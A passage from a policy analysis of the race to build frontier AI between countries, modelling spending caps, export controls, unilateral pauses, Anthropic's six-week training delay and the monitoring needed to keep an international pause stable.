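A $4 billion cap on both developers still lets the leader win 70 per cent of the time, but the same cap on the leader alone reduces that to 13 per cent. Under any one-sided cap below $6 billion, the most the rival would ever spend, the leader can no longer discourage the rival, and the rival can discourage the leader instead. A loose one-sided cap also raises total spending, which exceeds the uncapped $4.8 billion whenever the cap is between about $4.2 billion and $6 billion (own calculation).

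A cap of $2 billion on the leader alone still slows the frontier. The larger of the two budgets averages $1.8 billion, half of its average without a cap, because the rival has no reason to spend much more than a leader that can't respond (own calculation). A government might accept this result if it cared only about the size of the largest model, but probably not if it also cared who trained it.

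Luck changes the odds here, as it does for the other extreme results. In the simple Tullock contest, a $2 billion limit on the leader's total spending lowers its chance of winning only from 62.5 to 58 per cent. The rival would spend less than $2 billion anyway, so applying the limit to it as well would make no difference. A $225 million limit on the leader alone lowers its chance to 19 per cent (own calculation), so a strict one-sided cap is dangerous for the leader in either model.

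### Whether the rival can pass the leader unaided

These calculations assume that a dollar buys the rival as much progress as it buys the leader, whatever the leader does. But followers copy the leader, so Lifland and colleagues argue for slowing American companies even before China agrees to do the same. Chinese companies would then have weaker models to train on, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

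To get ahead, though, a rival has to do its own research. Suppose a dollar of the rival's unaided training achieves only a fraction e of what the leader's dollar does. Since the rival never spends more than 6, the best model it would ever train is 6e, measured by what that model would cost the leader. Under a one-sided cap of 2, it can pass the leader only if

6e > 2, which means e > 1/3.

The leader wins about 10 per cent of the time if e is just above a third, but about 90 per cent if e is just below, because it can then outspend anything the rival would try (own calculation). The case against a domestic cap therefore depends on how good the rival's own research is, which the usual measures of the gap between countries don't separate from copying.

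*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, measured by how long ago a proprietary model reached the same score. The Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) is less favorable to the same model, which scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth on an earlier version of the index, before an October revision added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests.

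tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that for a decision about slowing down, the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, from domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, bought training environments and distillation (training on another model's output). They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and companies can do something about it.

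American companies have begun to restrict copying by their rivals, and 祁 expects this to force followers to rely more on their own models, compute and methods. If the gap between American and Chinese AI now widens, that would be weak evidence that Chinese progress depended on copying, and hence that an American slowdown would slow China too. The evidence would be weak because American companies are also using AI to speed up their research, which would widen the gap by itself. The restrictions also weaken the case for domestic pacing, because slowing the leader no longer slows its rivals once they stop copying it.

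### How long a leader can stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how copying affects a race between two countries. The follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of

a + δG.

The second term fades as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy. If a is constant and the gap starts at G₀, the follower draws level after

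ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ months.

A follower that did only its own research, at a constant speed, would close a six-month gap in six months. If diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of its initial progress, it needs twelve months, because it slows down as it runs out of things to copy. It closes a sixth of the original gap per month at first, but only about a thirtieth per month at the end (own calculation).

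Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and works out how much diffusion would make them consistent, so the twelve months are not a forecast. Nobody has measured the share of the follower's progress that diffusion supplies, but with the same catch-up time, a raw lead of eight months would imply 58 per cent and a lead of four months would imply 94 per cent.

A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibrated model, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date, and the leader can match that pace with about 0.86 per cent of its compute. The best common rule for three domestic labs in Gan's earlier model was lower, at 0.06 per cent. A country that adopted that rule while a foreign follower kept racing would lose its lead after about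 13.6 months.

The form of the domestic rule also matters. The table shows the probability of catastrophe anywhere in the world when only the leader's country restrains itself.

| Rule in the leader's country | Keeps the lead | Catastrophe, if the first finisher ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | Yes, barely | 29% | 94% |
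| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | No | 71% | 96% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | Yes | 41% | 86% |
| 2.5% for capability research, 5% for safety | Yes | 57% | 83% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 5% for safety | Yes, barely | 72% | 72% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Yes | 97% | 99% |

(Gan's results, rounded.)

The ceiling on monthly risk makes matters worse because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable. The follower then catches up and runs its own less careful programme at the most dangerous stage. Fixed shares, by contrast, spread the delay over the whole period.

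The third column is based on the assumption that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field also ends the danger from the other country, perhaps by using that AI defensively. Without that assumption, most of the benefit of acting alone disappears, because the follower still goes through the dangerous period. A government that relies on a unilateral pause needs to explain how its own success would make the rival's programme safe.

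### The argument over starting at home

Supporters of domestic pacing don't think it is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause domestic AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

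Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. But he wants to go more slowly. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks another year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could gain that time without giving up the American lead.

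The two disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. If a year is enough, the leader in Gan's model can take that year alone, provided its lead really is twelve months and it uses the time for safety research. No domestic rule can provide enough time if safety work takes five years.

Other critics reject even a short slowdown. Leavy (2026), for example, titles his article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *America First*, by contrast, doubts that China would overtake a slower United States, arguing that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. That may be true, but a country that can't match today's frontier could still reach it if it stopped advancing for long enough.

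### Export controls as a cap on the laggard

A government can also restrict only foreign developers. Suppose export controls hold the laggard to $2 billion of training while the leader has no limit. The leader can now guarantee a win by spending $2 billion, so its expected gain rises from $4 billion to $8 billion. It wins 97 per cent of the time, and total spending falls from $4.8 billion to $1.9 billion (own calculation). The leader's average spending falls from $3 billion to $1.7 billion, because it can discourage the laggard with less.

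Export controls on a rival give a government room to cap its own companies. If the controls hold the laggard to $1.9 billion, a domestic limit of $2 billion doesn't affect the leader's odds, because the leader can still outspend the laggard. A country that wants to slow its own companies without losing the race should therefore set its cap a little above what its foreign rivals can reach, allowing for their methods as well as their chips.

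Real controls are easier to get around than a hard cap. A laggard may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy worse ones at home, so the controls work partly by making it pay more for compute. If each unit of compute costs the laggard twice as much, the leader's chance of winning rises only from 70 to 85 per cent (own calculation). Better training methods also help the laggard get around the limit. If training becomes three times as efficient, a laggard held to $2 billion wins 10 per cent of the time instead of 3 (own calculation). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as very inventive with far less computing power, and warns that the American lead in AI testing and safeguards may not last.

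Anthropic has called for stricter export controls and complained that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The two policies work on different parts of the follower's progress. In Gan's model, a 10 per cent cut in the follower's own research and a 10 per cent cut in diffusion each lengthen the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. Larger cuts differ more:

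| Restriction on the follower | Catch-up time | Catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

(Gan's results, assuming that the first finisher ends the danger.)

Because research has diminishing returns in the model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter requires cutting its research compute by 44 per cent (own calculation). Even then, the leader gains only about six weeks. Stopping half of all copying gives the leader nearly three months. Gan doesn't estimate what either policy would cost or whether a government could carry it out.

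### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, tried a limited form of unilateral restraint. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for slower development.

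Lifland writes that, in the AI Futures Project's forecast, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length (own calculation). The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic has delayed one training run but hasn't stopped its research, so it can keep looking for better methods and use them when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to post-training anyway.

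Restricting how companies use their models for research would have more effect. Amodei proposes that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

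If these estimates are right, Anthropic's delay barely helps foreign rivals catch up, because two or three days is small compared with even Raschka's 93-day gap. The delay may have a larger effect by improving security, its other purpose. Better security makes the company's weights harder to steal, which would slow followers who rely on theft. The forecast of two to three days doesn't include this effect.

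### Why both countries might accept a cap neither would adopt alone

More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which observes that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. We can use the auction to calculate how strong this pressure is. Each country here has one developer, and its government shares the developer's goals.

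| Who faces the cap | Cap of $2 billion: leader gains | Cap of $2 billion: rival gains | Cap of $225 million: leader gains | Cap of $225 million: rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Only the leader | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Only the rival | 8 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |

(Own calculations of expected gains, in billions of dollars.)

At $225 million, both countries do better with a common cap than with none. But if one country keeps to the cap, the other gains by abandoning it, and the leader prefers to have no cap on itself whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which either country would lose by changing course alone but both would gain by changing together. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived dangers of rushing exceed the advantage of arriving first.

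At $2 billion, the leader prefers no cap and would sign only if it valued the added safety at more than $1 billion. A common ceiling lets the rival catch up, whereas an agreement that freezes both countries at their current levels preserves the lead. A freeze should therefore be easier for the leader to accept and harder for its rival.

### The clock on an agreement

Gan studies such a freeze, in which both countries stop capability research, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent after a 12-month pause and 2.3 per cent after a 36-month pause, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. A unilateral 12-month pause lowers it to 29 per cent, nearly as much as a joint one, but the leader can't pause for longer without losing its lead.

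Each country is better off cooperating than racing, but better off still if it advances in secret and the other fails to respond. In Gan's illustration, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, so once it discovers the cheating it would rather restart its own programme. If it discovers this in time with probability p, cheating doesn't pay as long as

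1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 32 per cent.

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, and the cheated country has w months in which to act, so p = 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 per cent requires mw to be at least 0.383. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to about 0.056, and the agreement therefore needs a window of at least

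0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up. It then shrinks because, in the model, both countries' compute doubles every six months even though nobody uses it to improve AI models. A follower that starts cheating later can use more chips to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) |
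|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

(Gan's results, with the costs worked out from the paper's payoffs.)

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement supportable through month 31.8. After that, the calculation no longer applies, because the time left in the planned 36-month pause is shorter than a cheat would need to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

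Other changes move the date by as much:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
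| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

(Gan's results.)

Export controls can therefore both help and hurt cooperation. A follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond. But if the leader would also do better in an open race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

### How much the dates depend on

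Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and no evidence supports the values. The calculation also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. The model further assumes that monitoring findings are always true and that a country that restarts in time fully recovers its position. Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so a good treaty may still fail if the countries don't trust each other.

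Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the frozen frontier. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish first, at month 39.6, because the follower's research is slow. Cheating therefore isn't worth much unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it for an attack.

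The most awkward assumption is the 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race implied by the payoffs, because the rest of the paper's scenario implies 80 per cent. With the scenario's figures, a leader whose rival cheats would at first rather wait than join so dangerous a race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat credible, but cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, cooperation is worth less, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement lasts about three days. These dates are all much less certain than the general point that growing compute shortens the time to respond.

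Monitoring can also deter cheating without making it likely to fail. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that did cheat would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement (own calculation).

### What reciprocal caps need

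A treaty that limits training but lets chip stocks grow allows countries to build up the means of breaking it. The most direct remedy is to limit the chips as well. In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing. In practice, better algorithms could still shorten it, so the treaty would also have to restrict algorithm research or require its publication.

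If chips keep accumulating, inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on. A one-year deadline for detecting violations is short enough in the first month. By month 12, a cheating follower needs only 8.6 months, so detecting the violation after ten months would be too late. Negotiators could set a deadline that shortens on a schedule, or end the pause earlier.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine hardware as well as digital records. It argues that a training run would then be extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a large run in a declared building, but less plausible for algorithmic research on a few chips. Permanent inspectors might also be cheap for what they detect, and the cost of monitoring decides whether the countries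 can agree at all.

Each side also needs to be able to restart quickly, and the other has to believe that it would. A country that dismissed its researchers or dismantled its clusters would be safer in one respect but slower to respond, and in Gan's example a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months. Verified safety research on both sides lengthens the agreement by making cooperation more valuable, and the same inspectors could verify that research.
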